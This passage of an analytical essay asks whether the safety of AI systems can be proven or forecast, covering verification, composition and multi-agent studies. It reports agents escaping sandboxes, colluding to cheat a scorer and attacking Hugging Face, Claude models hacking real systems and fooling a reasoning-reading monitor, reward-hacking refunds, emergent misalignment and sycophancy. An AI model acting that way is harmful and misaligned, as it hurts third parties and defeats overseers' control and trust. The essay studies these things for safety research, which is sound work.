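This result applies to methods that must work for all programs, and it doesn't establish how likely any particular program is to be unsafe. Kang and Kim also set a strict standard, under which a claim without a proof has no assurance at all. A company that wants to know how often its assistant books the wrong date doesn't need that standard, because 1,000 error-free trials that resemble real bookings put an upper bound on the likely error rate. The standard makes more sense against an attacker, who can keep searching for an input the testers missed.

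Strictly speaking, Turing's theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could check them all. But 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits.

### Proving something about every case

A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases by using an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that no step of the program can make false. For the payment service, the invariant is that the month's total spending is at most $500. This is true at the start of the month, when the total is zero. The service approves a purchase only if the total including that purchase is at most $500, so no approval can make the invariant false. The proof therefore covers every possible sequence of requests, including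 requests from models that nobody has built yet.

Turing's theorem allows proofs about particular programs. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system that contains an agent so that its safety is proven from the start, rather than build it first and look for a proof later.

They also explain how a proof that looks correct can still be misleading. The program that checks proofs may have a bug. In 2026, for example, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several flaws, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to derive a false statement in two different ways. The axioms might contradict one another, although mathematicians have studied this possibility for a century. The formal definition of a violation may differ from what people meant. Finally, the real system may be able to do something that its mathematical description leaves out. Kang and Kim think this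 last problem separates security from mathematics, because theorems aren't deployed on servers where attackers can probe them.

### Two safe agents and an unsafe pair

Proof would be much easier if safety were compositional, meaning that a system is guaranteed to be safe if all its components are. Developers could then check each new component separately and add it to a system they had already checked. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that, in a simple model of AI agents, safe components can form an unsafe system.

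In this model, a system has a set of capabilities, and rules describe how it can gain more. Each rule has one or more preconditions and fires only when all of them are present. The system never loses a capability. The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is every capability the system has after starting with *A* and applying the rules until they add nothing new. Spera calls a set safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

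The smallest counterexample has three capabilities, *u*, *v* and *f*, and only *f* is forbidden. The only rule is that *u* and *v* together produce *f*. For example, *u* could be reading customers' private records, *v* sending email to outsiders, and *f* leaking the records.

| Who has what | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has *u* | cl({*u*}) = {*u*} | yes |
| Another agent has *v* | cl({*v*}) = {*v*} | yes |
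| The two work together | cl({*u*, *v*}) = {*u*, *v*, *f*} | no |

The failure depends on the rule having two preconditions. If every rule had only one, each capability the pair reached would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. The agent with that starting capability could have reached the same result alone, so two safe agents would always make a safe pair.

Spera admits that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have spent decades studying how attackers combine permissions. The example is still a valid warning to any company that approves agents one at a time. But it assumes that two agents working together pool everything they can do. If the agent that sends email never receives the private records, the pair cannot leak them by email. To represent that arrangement, the model would need more detailed capabilities and rules, such as "sending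 email that contains records".

If the rules are known, the model also provides a fast way to find everything a system can reach. Each rule gets a counter that starts at its number of preconditions. Whenever a capability becomes available, the algorithm subtracts one from the counter of every rule that requires it. When a counter reaches zero, that rule's results become available too. Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris has 12 capabilities and 8 rules. The system starts with the ability to understand the request and look up the customer's profile, and it ends with all 12 capabilities. The last is the ability to offer a discounted package, which requires a flight, a hotel and insurance. The calculation takes 14 subtractions, one for each precondition in each rule. The time needed grows in proportion to the size of the list of rules, so a company could repeat the calculation every time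 it adds a tool.

Spera examined 900 records of tasks that used several tools, from two public datasets, and found at least one joint precondition in 42.6% of them. The figure was 47.4% in one dataset, where an automated rule identified the dependencies. Two people checked a tenth of those records and mostly agreed with each other. In the other dataset, which came with labels for the dependencies, the figure was 36.5%. Spera planned to use two more datasets but had not yet done so. These results are evidence that joint preconditions are common in ordinary work, such as a price comparison that needs both flights and hotels. They do not measure how often two safe agents make an unsafe pair, because almost all of these combinations could be harmless. Spera also has a commercial interest in the method as an employee of Minerva CQ, and the paper lists a provisional patent on it.

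### The rule that nobody wrote down

The closure is only as complete as the list of rules. If the list omits just one rule, such as that two tools can be combined to leak records, the algorithm will report that the system is safe even though its calculation is correct. The list can also include a component but omit one of its uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a package registry. According to Kang and Kim, the tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching software, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers.

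Kauffman's engine block, with its endless possible uses, shows this problem in its general form. Spera formalises Kauffman's adjacent possible as the set of capabilities that would each complete a rule missing just one precondition. This is useful for deciding which tools to worry about next. But Spera calculates the set from a fixed list of capabilities and rules, whereas Kauffman argued that nobody can complete such a list.

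Spera's framework also leaves out safeguards. In it, removing a capability from a safe system can never make the system unsafe, because capabilities only add to what the system can reach. But a real system might include a monitor that blocks dangerous purchases, and removing that monitor could make the system unsafe.

Restriction can reduce the number of uses a company has to foresee. If the company allows a browser to open only ten approved sites, it does not have to foresee every use of the browser. As Kang and Kim point out, though, a barrier stops only what tries to pass through it. Someone still has to show that the system has no way around it.

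### Contracts between parts

Engineers can make safety compositional again. They give each part a contract, which states what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They then prove that each part satisfies its contract and that the contracts together ensure the whole system is safe. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, apply it to machines that a neural network controls. Let *N* be the network, *S* the ordinary software around it, and *W* the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole, they look for a contract ψ for the network such that:

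ψ(*N*), and for every *f*: if ψ(*f*), then Φ(*W*(*S*(*f*)))

The left-hand part is the claim that this network satisfies the contract, which a specialised solver can check. The rest is the claim that the whole system is safe with any controller that satisfies the contract, which engineers can prove without looking inside the network.

Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. The network receives the latest sensor reading *x*₀ and the previous one *x*₁, measured from the middle of the road, and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. Its contract is that whenever both readings are at most 3.25 in size,

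|*N*(*x*₀, *x*₁) + 2*x*₀ − *x*₁| < 1.25

If we put this into the equations for the car's motion, the old position, velocity and wind cancel out. Of the terms that remain, the latest change in the wind contributes at most 1 to the car's next position, the two sensor errors at most 0.5 and 0.25, and the network less than 1.25. These add up to less than 3, so the car stays on the road. The next sensor reading will then be below 3.25, so the assumption about the network's input still holds, and the same argument applies at every later step.

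If the developers retrain the network, they only have to check the inequality again, and the proof about the rest of the car still holds. But if the wind can change by 1.5 units per step, the total could reach almost 3.5, and the car might then leave the road even though the network hasn't changed. Developers can therefore use contracts to identify which changes require a new check, as long as someone notices that an assumption has failed.

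The method also works when different teams write parts of a program in different languages. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, built a lookup table partly in C and partly in a small language modelled on Rust. One part finds the right slot by dividing by the number of slots and taking the remainder. Its contract assumes that the number of slots is never zero and guarantees a result smaller than that number, so the other part will never read outside the table. The two parts call each other, which makes the proof harder, but Wu and colleagues proved that the combined machine-level code was safe from such errors.

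A contract would also prevent the leak in Spera's example. It could require that the agent sending email receives only text marked as public, and that the agent reading records never marks private text as public. Spera replies that assume-guarantee reasoning tests a fixed combination of parts against a property chosen in advance, while the closure covers everything that a growing set of capabilities can reach. That coverage is an advantage when tools change often, but both methods work only if somebody has described the danger.

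### Does the proof apply to the world?

The contract for the car concerns a network with two inputs. Language models are vastly larger, and the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The speaker, who maintains a popular program for testing software, is not opposed to formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Dalrymple and colleagues can answer that they would check the model's outputs, not its weights. The speaker's objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that it is accurate.

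*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates the limits of proof with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the physical process of landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

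The same essay argues that the most serious dangers from AI are too complicated to model at all. It considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Such a proof might require simulating a virus in a human body for years. The most advanced cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. This is a strong objection to one proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI that would verify whether the risk of harm from any given sequence stays below a set limit, but a much weaker one to their more modest proposal of a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That proof would require a list of forbidden sequences rather than a simulated body, though it would not cover new viruses.

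Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI is dangerous in the way many people fear, because an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan to seize power would have to predict the world well. This argument is not very convincing, because the AI's knowledge might be spread across billions of weights in a form that nobody can audit. The AI would also need to find only one path that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every path. Kang and Kim found the same asymmetry between attackers and defenders.

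Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and other outsiders can then dispute them, and a monitor can check some of them while the system runs. If the monitor detects a failed assumption, a simpler backup system can take over. A self-driving car needs such a backup because switching off its controller at full speed would be dangerous.

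### From gatekeepers to firewalls

Dalrymple designed the largest test of these ideas so far, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim, in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Showing this was supposed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that would verify the AI's proposed actions.

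The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs, and dropped a planned funding round for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

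Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. An earlier American programme set a good precedent by producing verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. A verified firewall could protect a power grid from an attacking AI without anyone having to predict the AI's behaviour, although the proof would cover only the attacks that its specification rules out.

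This is close to what the critics recommended. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* favoured verifying the code that runs power plants and water treatment facilities, and expected AI to help more with finding proofs than with modelling the world. Ammann similarly expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Both also raise a problem that better proofs will not solve. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet may receive a valid proof that some system is safe, but can't easily tell whether that is the system they are using.

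## Whether adding tools, memory or other agents has predictable effects

A proof can show that an assistant will never spend more than $500 a month, but not whether it will do better work with three other agents than alone. To predict that, researchers have to run experiments and then check whether the results carry over to new cases. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) attempts both.

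### One agent or a team

Kim and colleagues took nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and arranged them in five ways:

- A single agent works alone.
- In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
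- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others talk among themselves.

Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total token budget. Across the six benchmarks, there were 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table shows the change in success rate compared with a single agent, averaged over the models.

| Kind of task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
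| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Jobs at a computer terminal | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70.0% | −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for a centralised team. In Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% for an independent team.

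The run records explain much of the difference. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Financial questions, by contrast, require reading many sources, which several agents can do at once.

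Each team in this study shares the same total budget as a single agent and uses part of it on messages. Companies that add agents usually pay for more computing as well, so the study may understate what extra agents can contribute. Its main models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old.

The effect of a new member depended on the team's arrangement too. Kim and colleagues tested teams of mixed models on the web-research benchmark. All seven mixed centralised teams did worse than a team made up only of the stronger model, by 12.6 percentage points on average. Six mixed decentralised teams did 2 points better on average. A forecaster would therefore need to know how a team is arranged to predict the effect of adding a weaker model.

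### Choosing a team and forecasting its score

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, how well a single agent does, and several measures of coordination. For combinations left out of the fitting, it picked the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Yet its cross-validated R² was only 0.373, where

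R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the actual success rate, *ŷ* is the forecast and *ȳ* is the average success rate. Perfect forecasts give an R² of 1, and always forecasting the average gives 0. An R² of 0.373 means the squared errors are 63% as large as those from always forecasting the average, so the typical error is only about 21% smaller.

Both numbers can be true because many errors cancel when one compares arrangements. Suppose a single agent would succeed 30% of the time and a centralised team 40%, but the formula predicts 50% and 60%. Both forecasts are 20 points too high, perhaps because the task is harder than the formula accounts for, but choosing the team is still right. A company could use such a formula to decide how to organise its agents, but not to promise customers a success rate.

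The fit got worse as the study grew. An earlier version, with 180 combinations on four benchmarks, reported an R² of 0.513. Adding two benchmarks reduced it to 0.373, even though Kim and colleagues refitted the formula. The 87% figure is the same in both versions, so it may come from the smaller set. They concede that success rates are hard to predict when they withhold a whole benchmark.

Kim and colleagues ran a more demanding test of the formula with three newer models, but only on web research. All three have the same score on the index of general ability that the formula uses, so the formula made the same forecasts for each.

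| Arrangement | Forecast | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralised | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralised | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The forecasts were respectable, with an average error of 7.7 points. But the formula predicted that the hybrid team would do best with every model, and that team never came first. With GPT-5.2, a company that chose the hybrid team would have done worse than with a single agent. For familiar models, ranking the arrangements was easier than forecasting their scores, but for new models the ranking failed first. The differences between arrangements were small, and the formula's errors no longer cancelled out because it overrated hybrid teams much more than centralised ones.

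### What the numbers say about errors and tools

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. The 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced along the way, and isn't a ratio of failure rates. On the first four benchmarks, independent teams failed 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% of the time, compared with 53%).

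In the earlier version, this amplification seemed to do more damage on tasks with more tools. The *p*-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong by chance if no real one existed, was 0.007. With six benchmarks it was 0.33, which is no longer evidence for the pattern. Amplification was also linked to the single agent's success rate (*p* = 0.022), but this link was not statistically significant after correcting for testing 19 predictors at once.

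The formula was poorly suited to detecting such effects. Kim and colleagues gave each of the five arrangements a single amplification figure and used it for every model and benchmark. The figure therefore took only five different values, and any other difference between the arrangements could explain the results equally well.

The evidence about tools has a similar weakness. The benchmarks offer between 2 and 16 tools, but the study did not vary the number of tools for the same task. The benchmark with 16 tools is also the one about office work, so its results could reflect the type of task rather than the number of tools. When Kim and colleagues took into account that all 260 results came from just six benchmarks, the *p*-value for the number of tools rose from below 0.001 to 0.172. Teams may plausibly waste effort when there are many tools, but the study doesn't establish this.

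The best-supported finding is that adding agents tends to make results worse when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues derived this threshold from their first four benchmarks. When they added two more with new kinds of task, it correctly predicted the results for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark. Some of this success may be an artefact, though, because each of those results rests on only 20 tasks. A single agent that gets lucky on so few tasks scores high, which makes a team look worse by comparison.

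In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) tries to derive such patterns instead of fitting them to data. Banu uses a diagram of which agents can observe which others to prove theorems about when errors multiply and when dividing up the work helps or hurts. The theorems agree qualitatively with published benchmarks, but those results were already available. A company also needs to know whether using a team of agents will reduce its successes by 2% or by 70%.

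### Memories and conventions

Giving an assistant a memory might help it book more flights correctly but also lead it to do things its owner never wanted, and success rates would show only the improvement. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change themselves as they work, for example by keeping notes on what succeeded or by writing tools to reuse. They call the harmful drift that can result "misevolution". Some agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests as their memories filled up, and some wrote tools with security flaws and then reused them. In one of their illustrations, a customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds earn good ratings and starts giving refunds to customers who never asked for one.

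Every record in that agent's memory could be accurate. A developer could foresee the general problem, since the agent is pursuing good ratings at the company's expense, much like the departments in Hendrycks's example. How far the agent drifts is harder to forecast because it depends on which customers happen to come first.

Groups of agents can also develop behaviours that no member showed alone. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent had information only about its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Some names became the convention more often than others, even when agents tested individually had shown no preference. A minority of agents that always used a different name could sometimes change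 the convention.

Anyone who knew the rules could have predicted that a convention would form, because agents were rewarded for agreeing. Tests of single agents could not show which names populations would favour. After running enough populations, one could estimate the odds of each name winning, just as one can estimate the odds of a glider appearing in the Game of Life.

In these experiments, the researchers controlled every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, compares this with platforms that several organisations share under agreed rules, and with the open internet, where nobody is in charge. On the open internet, failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation can control. Forecasting also becomes harder, because a company may never learn that somebody else has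 added an agent. The report lists methods for evaluating groups of agents among the gaps that remain.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, with each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The test was designed on the assumption that the agents would work separately, but METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board.

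METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort.

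The package registry, a software store the sandboxes shared, made the difference because the agents could also use it to communicate. Without communication, 1,200 agents only do more of what one agent does, like the ten thousand copies of an assistant that serve separate customers. Suppose one agent in a thousand would find a certain trick. If 1,200 agents work separately, about one will use it. If they share notes, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds it, and then all 1,200 can use it. Sharing notes doesn't make any individual agent more capable, so a test of single agents would give the same result as before.

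Communication also made new behaviour possible. Defense One (2026) reports that some agents sacrificed themselves for the attack. Testing one agent in isolation could not reveal this, because there would be no other agents to benefit from the sacrifice.

Defense One reports that Ajeya Cotra, who co-led METR's investigation, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones. But there was already documented evidence before the attack that agents in separate sandboxes might communicate. OpenAI's technical report describes agents unexpectedly using the store to communicate in May, and compromising it in early July, which caused an outage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

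It was harder to foresee that a few messages would lead to a joint attack by hundreds of agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside investigators could not trace how this happened from the beginning because OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July.

Anthropic later tested its own models in a simplified simulation of the incident, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged exploiting flaws in scoring, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs. For these models, a message board was not enough to produce an attack without a tendency to cheat. A simulation with Claude can't show what OpenAI's agents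 would have done without the board, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

### Tests with an accidental internet connection

Anthropic had its own incidents involving an unintended network connection. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did. In seven runs across four models, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic believes this would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

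The same connection led to different behaviour in different models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was targeting was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were not, and published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

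Anthropic restarted the models from points within these runs, sometimes with altered evidence, to find out how much depended on chance. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue if there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little when the signs of a real internet became clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck, and that run alone made it look safer than it was.

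Anthropic also changed its explanation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. If developers can misread an incident even with the full transcript, their forecasts of similar incidents deserve some caution.

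Anthropic had not seen misbehaviour this severe in tests before release. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It had seen milder forms of the same behaviour but had underestimated how severe it could become. In one of these milder cases, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after earlier describing the practice as unethical.

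How often such behaviour occurs depends greatly on the situation. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search found six of the seven runs, or about one in every 23,500 transcripts. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with an impossible task, in which an automated tester tried to bring out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Neither figure is the rate for ordinary use, and Anthropic says it does not know how common its simulated conditions are in practice.

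Which model behaved more safely also depended on the simulation. In the exercise with the impossible task, Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. In coding tasks that tempted models to leave their sandbox, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, while Sonnet 5 tried in 26% of runs.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers gave it internet access on purpose. The behaviour therefore did not depend on the access being accidental. In both cases, the model had a live connection and was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

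### Monitors are components too

The effects of safeguards can also be hard to predict, even though developers design them for a single purpose. Anthropic checked how several of its safeguards would have handled three of the incidents. One, which reviews each action before it takes effect, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. When blocked in a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar.

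Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that nothing was real, and the monitor, also a language model, treated this as true. In this case the monitor worked much worse with more information, the opposite of what a developer might reasonably expect.

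### Unforeseen or unforeseeable

Roli, Succi and Kauffman's term "unprestatable" seems too strong for these incidents, because it would mean that nobody could have listed them among the possibilities beforehand. One can work out from permissions alone that agents able to write to and read from the same store can use it to exchange messages. Spera's proof that safe agents can form an unsafe system was a general warning of the same kind. In Anthropic's case, the testers clearly knew that an internet connection would matter, since they told Claude that there was none.

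A good objection to this is that clues are easy to find afterwards. A list of every conceivable misuse of a shared store would include the July attack, but also hundreds of events that never happened. Such a list is not much help to a company that can guard against only a few of them. Anthropic's recreations have a similar problem, because the company already knew what to recreate.

As with task scores, a fair test would need probabilities stated in advance. Forecasters who knew the system and the new component would estimate the probability of each serious kind of misbehaviour they could think of, and of any serious misbehaviour not on their list. The developer would then add the component in an isolated environment and run the system for long enough to resemble real use.

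If the forecasters put the chance of an unlisted event at 10% each time, they should expect about two such events in 20 separate trials. Eight or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such series. A single series with that many might only show that these forecasters were overconfident. If surprises continued at that rate even after forecasters had studied many earlier incidents and raised their estimates, Landgrebe and Smith would have a strong case. If surprises became rarer, or forecasters learned how many to expect, the failure to foresee the July attack would look like a failure to use the available evidence.

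Hardly any records exist yet for testing whether the effects of adding components can be predicted. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones. For forecasting, companies would also have to log the components they added without incident, because they can't calculate how often a new component leads to an incident from the incidents alone.

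## Whether small changes in training have predictable effects

A company can also change its assistant by training the model a little more. Developers call this fine-tuning when they start from a finished model and add a fairly small set of examples. The new component is then a dataset or a reward signal, and its effects are spread across the model's weights. An engineer who adds a browser can list what it allows the assistant to do, but can't make such a list for 6,000 training examples.

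### Insecure code

The best-known surprise of this kind came from training a model on a programming dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and received code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new examples.

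Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored. It gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Its outputs included a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband consider a hitman, and a claim that AIs should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values.

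Control experiments by Betley and colleagues narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but were not hostile in general. In the most informative control, the training replies contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class, and the misalignment mostly disappeared. The same code therefore had different effects depending on whether the reply deceived the user. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the intent the model perceives behind the code.

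The effect also varied by model, from nearly absent in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the most affected openly available model, Qwen-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, suggests in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that weaker models may not understand why an undisclosed flaw is bad. Other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, do affect weaker models.

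These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure misalignment. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose, even in models that had seemed unaffected. A reader commenting on the *Model Organisms* post objects that the headline results rely on hand-picked questions or on formats that resemble the training data. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that several harmless datasets also produce "misalignment" under the usual scoring, which counts some answers it shouldn't. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that two models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which of eight behaviours have changed. These problems cast doubt on the exact figures, but they don't explain why the control models behaved so differently from the ones trained on insecure code.

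### What researchers had expected

Before publishing their result, Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who did not know it and found that those researchers did not expect it. After publication, some people said on Twitter that it was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment*, which quotes the exchange, argues that most of them were misremembering what they had believed.

The survey is better evidence than anyone's later recollection, though Evans calls it a "little survey". It shows that the result surprised people who had thought about it briefly. Someone who had spent a month on the question might not have been surprised, but Evans knows of no earlier theoretical argument that predicted the result.

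Training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in other areas too. A partial explanation is that this training changes the character of the assistant that the model imitates. Hardly any text in the model's original training data describes an assistant that is malicious about Python and kind about everything else. A generally bad character is more familiar and explains the insecure code equally well. If this is right, a forecaster should ask what sort of person would have written the training examples.

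Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that all fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. The model then said its name was Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the data contained no politics. A filter that checked each example separately would have passed all 90.

The question is less helpful in other cases. The same team found by accident that training some models to use 19th-century bird names made them behave as if they lived in that century. One, for example, named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, a model that had been made to like owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers preferred owls about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only the numbers would have had no reason to predict this. The effect was far stronger when both models came from the same original model.

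### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly candid account of how a change in training caused this.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

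A modest change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse the direction of training. As an invented example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than an honest one on the main signal but 0.5 points higher on user ratings. If ratings count for a fifth as much as the main signal, the flattering answer ends up 0.1 points behind, and training discourages it. If ratings count for half as much, it ends up 0.05 points ahead, and training encourages it.

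OpenAI's tests on prepared questions looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements were positive. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

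A test for flattery would probably have caught the problem, provided that a bad result could block the release. For example, testers could have asked the model to assess the same business plan twice, described once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compared the verdicts. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and discouraged it in its written principles, but none of its release tests measured it. A larger user trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because OpenAI judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just taught the model to win that kind of feedback.

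This effect was much easier to foresee than hostility from training on insecure code. People like being agreed with, so a training signal based on their ratings will tend to reward agreement. The size of the effect was harder to predict because it depended on several changes at once.

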